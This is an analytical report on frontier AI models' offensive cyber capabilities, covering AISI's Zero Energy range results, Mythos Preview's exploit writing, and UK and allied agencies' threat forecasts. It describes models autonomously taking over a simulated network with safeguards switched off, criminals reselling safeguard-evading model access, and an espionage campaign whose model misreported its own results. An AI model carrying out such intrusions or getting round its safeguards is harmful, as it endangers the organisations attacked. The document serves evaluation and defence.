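Epoch AI had much less evidence about finding vulnerabilities, since no suitable benchmark was still hard enough. It looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations recorded, which was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Project Glasswing was paying for a great deal of searching in those months, which weakens what looks like strong evidence for a jump in capability. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on running them.

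There is some evidence that other AI tools would have done about as well as Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The best test case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program and has been checked unusually well, so Mythos Preview may still have had a larger advantage on neglected software.

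Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws came mostly from judging their severity better and raising fewer false alarms. The model's skill at writing exploits helps with this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

The jump in exploit writing is probably the more worrying result for a cyber agency. A model that is good only at writing exploits can still attack organisations that are slow to install patches, because it can use vulnerabilities that are already known.

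### Zero Energy

AISI's early ranges had a planted route to the goal, so solving one showed only that a model could follow that route. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The work took five months.

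The company's network is divided into separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. It has many of the protections that a careful real company would have, including software on each machine that watches for attacks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate computer for administrators. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part. The testers told them only the goal and gave them no internet access.

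AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that time, including Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but the median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task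 from passing it, and that the comparison does not show how long a human attacker would need.

AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. One rough comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, which by August could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

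The two Astra models' method for solving the range is perhaps more important than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in any of its earlier ranges, so defenders can't assume a network is safe just because it has no weakness that attackers already know how to use.

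AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's risk framework. A model can reach that level, for example, by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated lower, at "High". Zero Energy also prompted the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a public call for organisations to act.

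### From the test to a real attack

To take over a company's network with GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker must get the model to cooperate, gain a foothold in the network, go from there to administrative control, and finish before the defenders stop the attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances of each of these, given the ones before. Zero Energy measured the chance of getting from a foothold to control, in a setup that gave the models almost everything else.

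Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting the model to cooperate, a 50 per cent chance of getting a foothold and a 50 per cent chance of escaping the defenders. Even if the model then always succeeds, as it did in the test, the overall chance of success is only 2.5 per cent. An attacker with one particular company in mind will probably fail, but a criminal who tries a thousand companies, and doesn't mind which of them the model gets into, can expect to break into about 25.

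**Safeguards.** AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in company tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to estimate an attacker's chance of success from these rates. An attacker can retry refused requests, but an intrusion that takes 15 hours needs the model to keep complying throughout, while the company monitors the account. The safeguards clearly make an attack harder, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

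OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version that refuses less. Open models are a bigger concern in the longer run, because nobody can stop people who download them from removing the safeguards. In August the best open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. If that gap holds, almost anyone could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027. But it may not hold, and the AI Security Institute warned that its comparison of open and closed models doesn't predict whether open ones will repeat the recent jumps.

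**Active defenders.** Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, or keep their access once noticed. Fifteen hours, let alone 43, is plenty of time for a good security team to notice something. Irregular's own tests suggest that stealth is improving more slowly than the other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that evasion scores rose from 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 per cent.

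So the test probably overstates the danger to a bank with a security team on duty all night. It is a better guide to what would happen at a small company where nobody checks the alarms over the weekend, and an agency like the NCSC has to advise both.

In April, AISI said it planned to close this gap by building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Zero Energy added automatic protection but not real-time response. Until AISI adds that too, its tests can't show whether a model could succeed against defenders who respond to the attack, which is what large organisations care about most.

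AISI meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems, but a mistake in the setup let them reach some of these systems without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside world. AISI says the models effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold, though they still had no passwords.

The result therefore shows little about whether the models can break in from outside, but a lot about what they can do once inside. That matters because attackers can often get a foothold in other ways, such as tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. The Last Ones also starts from inside the network, so the two ranges are more alike in this respect than AISI intended. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network and report the results separately.

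Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A real network could be harder to hack because it is bigger and more confusing, or easier because it has more ways in. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The missing patches probably matter less than the missing protection, because many real organisations are even further behind on patching.

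All of these limits except the last make the models look more dangerous than they would be in a real attack. But AISI also thinks the test understates the models' abilities, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human expert steering the model could all improve performance. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a skilled human with a model is probably a more common threat for now than a model working alone.

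In a separate test, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but it did not succeed against any that were fully hardened. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, yet the same model solved it in every completed run. The two organisations evidently define "hardened" somewhat differently, and AISI's unintended foothold may also explain part of the difference in results. The results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can take over a small, well-built network from the inside if nobody intervenes, but they don't show that it can defeat the best-defended systems in the world.

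### Tests that wear out

The models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. If the models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would have more than doubled in the five months AISI spent building the range. Once the best models always pass a test, it can't show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, though it can still show that the new model is dangerous.

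One alternative is to test models on real software. Finding new flaws this way is convincing evidence of skill, but it is a poor way to compare models. The result depends on luck and on which program the tester picks, and once the tester discloses a flaw, no later model can discover it afresh. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to get around this by putting real systems in a controlled environment and fixing the conditions of each run, so that different models face the same task. Testers don't have to invent a vulnerable network, and the difficulty comes from real engineers' efforts to keep attackers out. The models still don't face active defenders, because the test environment has no security team.

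AISI plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, but so far it has published results only for OpenAI's. Their hacking ability on this range therefore can't yet be compared with that of Anthropic's or Google's latest models.

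## Turning evidence into a national threat assessment

AISI's tests measure what a model can do, but a national threat assessment has to estimate how attackers will use such models over the next year or two. In Britain, a team called NCSC Assessment writes these estimates and has published three on AI and hacking, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The first two are now old enough to compare with events.

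### How NCSC Assessment reaches a judgement

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the latest of the three, says the team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and openly available material. When the May 2025 assessment came out, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. Outsiders can see the conclusions but not the secret evidence, so they can't tell whether a given judgement comes from spying on hackers or from reading published research.

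NCSC Assessment follows the same rules as other British intelligence analysts. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand how an assessment would change if an assumption were wrong. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads the profession.) Analysts should also express uncertainty with the probability yardstick, which ties everyday phrases to seven ranges of probability and is described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*.

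| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The scale stops analysts from writing that something "might" happen, a statement that sounds like a judgement but can never be wrong. It has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22 per cent has to round up or down, and it has no term for an even chance. The government chose terms that match ordinary usage as closely as possible, but "realistic possibility" can still mislead. Many people would use the phrase for a one in five chance, whereas an intelligence analyst uses it for something only slightly less likely than not.

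A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence is. An analyst could call an attack "unlikely" after years of watching a group, or after a week of guesswork. The UK government therefore has a separate framework for rating analytical confidence. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments give probabilities without confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which judgements have strong support.

### Why a capable model is not enough

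A threat needs an attacker who wants to do harm, has the means and can find a way in. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the National Risk Register, similarly has officials assess terrorist and cyber attacks by combining the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage. A test on a cyber range mainly measures capability, and the capability is the model's rather than the attacker's, since an attacker still has to get access to the model and get it to follow their instructions.

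Access made a large difference in 2026. In April, criminals gained little directly from Mythos Preview because Anthropic had restricted who could use it, but by November they had other tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

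These attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC found their activity easy to detect. It was still a threat, because organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. One of the tools was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. An agency that followed only the strongest models would have missed much of this activity, since a mediocre model may do more damage than an excellent one if criminals can use only the mediocre one.

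Intent probably changes more slowly than access. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Some already had ambitious goals. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UK and EU governments blamed Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. Russia has repeatedly denied such accusations.

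According to the annual review, even state-linked hackers often got in through vulnerabilities that victims had not fixed, although patches were available. AI lets an attacker check far more organisations for these vulnerabilities, though it doesn't create them.

### The three assessments compared

The NCSC's first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), looked ahead to 2025. Its second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. The third, published alongside the NCSC's annual review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, looks ahead to 2028. The 2026 judgements in the table come from the review and from the speech that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne gave to launch it.

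| Question | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 (review and speech) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who benefits? | All kinds of attacker, with capable states best placed for advanced uses | A wider range of states and criminals, but only highly capable states get the full benefit | China, Russia and other states "highly likely" to use AI routinely by 2028 |
| How fast do attackers exploit flaws? | Faster than before, and AI is "highly likely" to speed this up | Within days of disclosure, and AI will "almost certainly" shorten this | Attackers can now find and exploit old flaws on a much larger scale |
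| How much can they automate? | Exploits and movement through networks still need human experts | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 | AI more likely to scale up existing methods than to find brand new vulnerabilities |
| What is the risk to critical infrastructure? | No separate judgement | AI "highly likely" to contribute to an increased threat | AI-powered malware "highly likely" in a ransomware attack by 2028 |

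The NCSC's 2024 assessment rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software), with a "significant uplift" from a low base. It expected AI to give them no help in moving between machines inside a network. For highly capable states, it saw a "realistic possibility" that AI would improve their malware and exploits.

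The 2024 assessment isn't entirely consistent about novices. Its table gives them a "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits, but its text says that any such uplift would highly likely be limited to attackers who were already capable. An agency that expects novices to write working exploits has to prepare for far more attackers than one that doesn't.

By May 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the results "as a service" to less skilled ones. The illegal resellers of 2026 roughly match this prediction. The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI help with finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which Mythos Preview provided eleven months later.

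The assessment was less accurate about where this ability would come from. The NCSC expected zero-day discovery to improve for skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own for the purpose, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in its programming. This makes the ability harder to contain, because an attacker who can get a good programming model may not need a specialised one. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely", which was sensible but gave readers little to plan with.

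The NCSC has also had to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In September 2026 David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI would help attackers more in the short term, because organisations couldn't yet rely on automated defences. The annual review says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can change them. These views are compatible if defenders need time to use their advantage, though organisations that rarely change their networks may never benefit from it.

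**How fast attackers exploit flaws.** In 2024 the NCSC said that the time between a patch's release and the first attacks was already shrinking, and that AI would help attackers find unpatched machines. The 2025 assessment put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days and said AI would "almost certainly" shorten it, up from "highly likely". By December 2026 the NCSC was asking organisations to patch many of their internet-facing systems within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This advice fits the forecast, but it doesn't measure how fast attackers move.

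Evidence from real attacks was slower to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had released patches at record rates that summer without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, even though the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

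Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements could be true. If criminals use AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total barely changes. The NCSC needs to track both numbers, because a rise in the total would mean more victims.

Most of the judgements from 2024 and 2025 describe trends, which makes them hard to prove wrong. In 2025, for example, the NCSC said that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. That was correct, but almost any amount of progress would have confirmed it. A reader learns more from a forecast that could clearly fail, such as the 2025 judgement on full automation.

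### Was "unlikely to 2027" wrong?

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", which on the yardstick means a 25 to 35 per cent chance. It said skilled attackers would need to stay involved.

The first serious challenge came within months, when Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group had used its Claude model for a large espionage campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign.

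The attacks were not fully automated, since people chose the targets and made some of the main decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is also doubtful that the attacks were "advanced", since the group relied mostly on existing tools.

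The judgement therefore held, but only narrowly. The NCSC had expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating "elements of the attack chain", and about four months later one group was automating most of it. The NCSC had also expected groups below the level of the most capable states to concentrate on commercial and open models, but this group worked for a major state and used a commercial product.

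This evidence also needs careful reading because nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that other researchers could check. The 80 to 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as work. For example, a person may take five minutes to choose which ministry to spy on, but that choice matters more than hours of searching through files.

The Zero Energy results of December 2026 challenge the forecast in another way. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help, and its original research arguably made the attack advanced. But the attack was not end-to-end, because the model effectively started with a foothold inside the network. It also faced no active defenders.

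If the NCSC's forecast is about what attackers will do, even a perfect result on a cyber range would not refute it. A laboratory can show that a model is skilled enough for a fully automated attack, but attackers may be unable to get the model, or they may not bother because simpler attacks, such as using stolen passwords, already make them enough money.

"Development" could also mean, more broadly, that someone has made such attacks possible. On that reading, the range results come much closer to refuting the forecast. The next sentence, about skilled attackers staying involved, suggests that the NCSC meant real operations, but the agency should have made that clear.

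A laboratory result can still make a forecast out of date. In May 2025 there was good reason to doubt that a model could complete a long intrusion by itself, and so to call full automation unlikely. That reason is now much weaker. If the NCSC made the same forecast for the end of 2027 today, "unlikely" would be hard to defend, even with less time left. The NCSC seems to have moved in this direction. KBY Technologies reports that the agency, in its December blog post, described risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, presumably including its own.

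The post also called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. "Possible" is not on the yardstick, so it is hard to tell what probability the NCSC meant. The phrase "could compromise" describes what the models are capable of rather than what attackers will do with them.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from accidents. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. These cases are closer to what the forecast describes than results from a cyber range are, because the systems belonged to real organisations. But nobody had set out to attack those organisations, and the models mostly used methods too basic to count as an advanced attack.

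To show that a fully automated advanced attack had happened, investigators would need a case in which someone gave an AI system only a goal, and the system broke into a defended network from outside and achieved that goal without a skilled person's help. The victim or a cyber agency would also have to confirm the account from traces the attack left.

Such proof may be hard to get. A victim's records show what happened on its network but not whether a person was directing the attack. The developer can see how a customer used its model, which is how Anthropic could estimate how much of the espionage campaign humans carried out. But if the attacker runs an open model on private computers, no developer can see how it is used, so the event could happen before anyone can prove it.

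The forecast's deadline is also unclear. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year, which is less than a month away, or until its end, which is more than a year away.

### How many "unlikely" events should happen?

If investigators confirmed such an attack, that wouldn't show that the NCSC had chosen the wrong probability, since it had allowed for roughly a three in ten chance. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so about three in ten of the events they judge "unlikely" (25 to 35 per cent) should happen. If none ever did, the forecasters should have called them "highly unlikely" or a "remote chance".

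Ten forecasts are too few for a precise check. If each event has a 30 per cent chance and the events are independent, there is about a 92 per cent chance that between one and five will happen. The chance of six or more is only about 5 per cent, so that result would be good reason to suspect the forecasters set their probabilities too low.

A single event is much weaker evidence. Suppose a minister thinks it equally probable that events the NCSC calls "unlikely" happen 30 per cent of the time, as they should, or 60 per cent. If one of them happens, the minister should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 67 per cent. That might be reason to ask the analysts some questions, but not to ignore their next report.

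The NCSC's judgements on AI are also correlated. Most of them depend on how quickly the models improve, so one unexpected advance could make several "unlikely" events happen together. The 2024 assessment explicitly assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) in the two years it covered, and warned that one could affect malware and the development of zero-day exploits. Stating this assumption is more useful than giving a probability alone, because readers know which developments should make them doubt the forecast.

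To check its calibration properly, the NCSC would have to collect many past judgements with clear deadlines and record which came true. Its published assessments on AI don't contain enough such judgements. Its classified assessments may, and the agency could publish a summary of its record without revealing sources.

### Critical infrastructure by 2028

The risk to critical national infrastructure received little separate attention at first. In 2025 the NCSC judged that faster exploitation of known flaws would "highly likely" contribute to a greater threat to infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly where industrial control systems had weak security. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences didn't keep up. The use of AI inside these organisations also gave attackers more to target. *The NCSC says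 AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the 2026 annual review repeats that concern.

In a June 2026 speech, Horne forecast more specifically that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a defence and security think tank. The annual review then judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. Ransomware locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays.

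The June forecast of 55–75 per cent and the November forecast of 80–90 per cent are about different events, so the higher figure doesn't show that the estimated risk rose. The June forecast would come true only if attackers exploited old technology on a large scale, whereas a single ransomware attack could be enough for the November one.

News reports often left out the probability or changed the event. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* said in June that hackers "will" use AI in this way. In November ABC News wrote that Britain would "likely" face AI attacks on infrastructure, one step below "highly likely" on the yardstick. Woollacott wrote of repeated attacks, probably by hostile states, although a single attack by criminals would be enough to fulfil the ransomware forecast. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*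 (2026), also left out the probability and said the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

"Highly likely" also sounds more alarming than it should here, because the forecast covers the whole country. In a hypothetical case where criminals carry out 20 ransomware attacks on British infrastructure before the deadline, and each has a 10 per cent chance of involving AI-powered malware, the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent, which counts as "highly likely". The forecast is therefore a poor guide to the danger facing any particular hospital or water company.

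It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast was right, because "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that uses a model while it runs or malware written with a model's help. Programmers now use AI for much of their work, and criminals probably do too, so malware written with AI may already have been used in an attack on a hospital without anyone noticing AI's role. Malware that uses a model while it runs would be a clearer sign of change.

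The NCSC's warning about China covers both intent and capability. Horne said in his speech that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and is best positioned to do so, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. The warning is not a forecast that China will attack. A government can want the ability to switch off another country's power and still hold back for years for fear of retaliation.

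A water company deciding how much to spend would benefit most from a forecast of how many similar companies will suffer an attack and how long their customers will go without service. As reported, the 2028 forecast covers neither. It would come true whether an attack made a clinic take an afternoon to restore its files from backup or left a city without water for a week.

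## What agencies say in public after a developer's disclosure

NCSC Assessment published its three AI forecasts sixteen to eighteen months apart. But when a developer announces a model that can hack, businesses and journalists want the agency's view within days, and the agency may not have used the model by then.

### What an agency has to decide

An agency can say nothing. This is sensible if it has no evidence of its own, but companies will then learn about the threat from the developer and the press. CISA said nothing publicly in April, when it had received only a briefing on Mythos Preview.

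An agency that speaks publicly must decide whether to name the model. Naming it makes the warning concrete, and a company director who has read about Mythos in the news will understand why the agency has written. But it also suggests that the danger comes from one product. A guest commentary for RUSI argued against treating Mythos as "an isolated breakthrough", since OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. By November criminals were attacking British organisations with cheap open models. A director who had worried only about Mythos might have assumed that Anthropic's restricted release had dealt with the problem.

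The agency also has to decide how far to vouch for the developer's claims. It can attribute a claim to the company, repeat it as fact, or test the model and publish its own result. Only testing adds evidence, and it requires access to the model.

How alarming a public statement should be depends partly on who is reading. A company that has ignored patches for years needs pressure to act, whereas a competent security team may need to hear that its current work is still the right work, so that it doesn't abandon that work to buy AI products. Who should deliver the message also depends on the audience. Engineers may pay more attention to a technical agency, but a minister's letter is more likely to reach the board.

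### Britain in March and April

The NCSC published a blog post called "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI" on 30 March, eight days before Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. It also wrote a post with AISI on how AI could help defenders make systems harder to attack, investigate threats and automate their response. AISI introduced the joint post in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* and presented this work as the counterpart to its research on AI agents' rapid progress in realistic attacks.

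AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement. AISI reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network but had failed on the industrial range.

On 15 April Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, cited this result in an open letter to business leaders. She wrote that AI models were becoming able to do work that "previously required rare expertise", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She named Mythos but took her evidence from AISI, which had found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". She also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded its own cyber access programme the night before, to show that the problem wasn't limited to one company.

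In the letter, Kendall reported AISI's finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. That figure is less solid than it looks. In February AISI had estimated 4.7 months, which means growing about sixfold in a year rather than eightfold. The estimate also measures the models' time horizon, not the harm they could do. A board that read "capabilities are doubling" could easily have thought the danger was doubling too.

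The government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). These included getting boards to take charge of cyber security and using Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic protections. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urged organisations to raise their standards in a separate letter to the *Financial Times*. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, thought the new models might be what finally "forces the hand of business leaders". Some of its members sell security products, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the message.

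Kendall also said in the letter that Britain had the world's most advanced capabilities for understanding frontier models, and promoted the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a forthcoming National Cyber Action Plan. Passages like these make a warning easier to dismiss as politics. A minister can hardly leave out what the government is doing, but a technical agency has less need to mention it.

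### Horne's "warning shots"

Horne's own remarks that month seemed mixed. He told the BBC that advanced AI tools could be a "net positive" for cyber security (Tidy, *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*). On 22 April he told Sky News that models such as Mythos were "warning shots" and that organisations needed to act with "10 times urgency" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). In the same interview he said he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities".

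These remarks are more consistent than they sound. Horne expected AI to expose organisations that hadn't installed updates, software makers that shipped poor code, and anyone still running equipment too old to patch. An NCSC speech quoted in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* lists almost the same groups. On this view, AI mainly makes old neglect more dangerous. The models are a net positive if organisations use them to fix weaknesses in time, and the phrase "warning shot" implies that the harm hasn't happened yet.

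Horne's reason for ruling out a national security threat is weaker. The flaw in OpenBSD did no known harm in the 27 years before Mythos Preview found it. Flaws like that become dangerous when somebody finds them, so "just exposing" vulnerabilities is a large part of what a skilled attacker does. His distinction makes sense for remedies, since a patch works equally well whether a person or a machine found the flaw, but it is little help in judging the size of the threat.

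A better reason for calm in April was that criminals didn't have Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's control over access wasn't perfect. At about the time of the interview, Reuters reported that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor's systems, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) by CAL-CSIC, California's state cyber security centre. CAL-CSIC put the number of users at three. Anthropic said it had revoked their access and knew of no other such problem.

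### The joint statement in June

In early June the NCSC was still presenting the models partly as good news. Its director of operations, Paul Chichester, told a London conference that people inside government were using them to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*). He said the models were "democratizing" authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, which used to need scarce specialists.

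The same month, the NCSC joined a much more urgent statement from the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, they wrote that frontier models would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They told boards to treat cyber security as a core business risk and to make sure their controls would work in a real incident and did not just exist on paper.

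The agency heads wrote about frontier AI models in general. Naming a model might have been awkward, because the US government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and imposed export controls on two of its models on 12 June. A general statement also stays relevant longer, and OpenAI had a comparable model by then.

Five agency heads signed the June statement, which gave it weight, but having to suit all of them made the text vague. They wrote that the models were "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", without explaining who anticipated this or what the industry expected. Companies could not tell from the statement whether to expect more ransomware, faster exploitation of known flaws or something else. In September Martin noted that other authorities, including the chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board and China's top intelligence official, had voiced similar concerns,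 but that the nature of the promised transformation was still unclear.

### New Zealand and the United States

On 23 April 2026, New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, which named Mythos Preview and wrote that "Anthropic says" the model can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. The NCSC added that other frontier models could also find vulnerabilities, but that getting them to produce a working exploit was not automatic and their safeguards made it harder.

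Most of the page consists of questions that senior leaders can put to their security teams, such as how the organisation would cope if it had to patch more often. That question is useful even to a director who doesn't believe Anthropic. The agency gave no opinion on whether Anthropic was right, so readers who wanted an independent view had to get it from AISI.

New Zealand's NCSC was less careful about attribution in a later report, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. The report again attributed the claim about exploits to Anthropic, but then stated without attribution that Mythos "has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities", a figure that also came from Anthropic. In June the NCSC published *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for people who run networks, which opens with frontier models as a group rather than with Anthropic's report.

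In the United States, the federal agencies joined the Five Eyes statement, and CISA mentioned AI as background to its June directive on patching. California's CAL-CSIC published a more detailed document about Mythos on 28 April, a six-page bulletin for the state's public bodies. Its main point was that agencies might have less time to find and patch exposed systems before an attack. It sorted its recommendations into immediate steps, steps for the next 30 to 90 days and longer-term work, which helps a small public body more than a general call for urgency.

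The bulletin is less reliable on the model itself. CAL-CSIC usually wrote "Anthropic reports" or "Anthropic claims", but in places it stated the company's claims as fact, including that Mythos was "a major jump in cyber capability". It gave 14 April as the date of the release to partners, a week after Anthropic announced the model and its launch partners. It also wrote of attackers who "increasingly use advanced AI models, like Claude Mythos", but gave no example of an attack that used Mythos. The sources it listed were Anthropic, Reuters and two security companies. An office without access to the model must rely mostly on such sources, and small errors and overstatements are hard to avoid when it writes quickly.

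### What had changed by December

By November the NCSC was using stronger language. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," Horne said at the launch of the annual review, as Constantin reports, and the NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience. It still expected, as it had in April, that AI would find the weaknesses organisations had neglected.

On 1 December AISI published the Zero Energy results and the NCSC published its blog post, "A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response". The day before, the prime minister had said that AI was at a "tipping point", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The day after, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that the government had not expected any model to solve the range until 2027.

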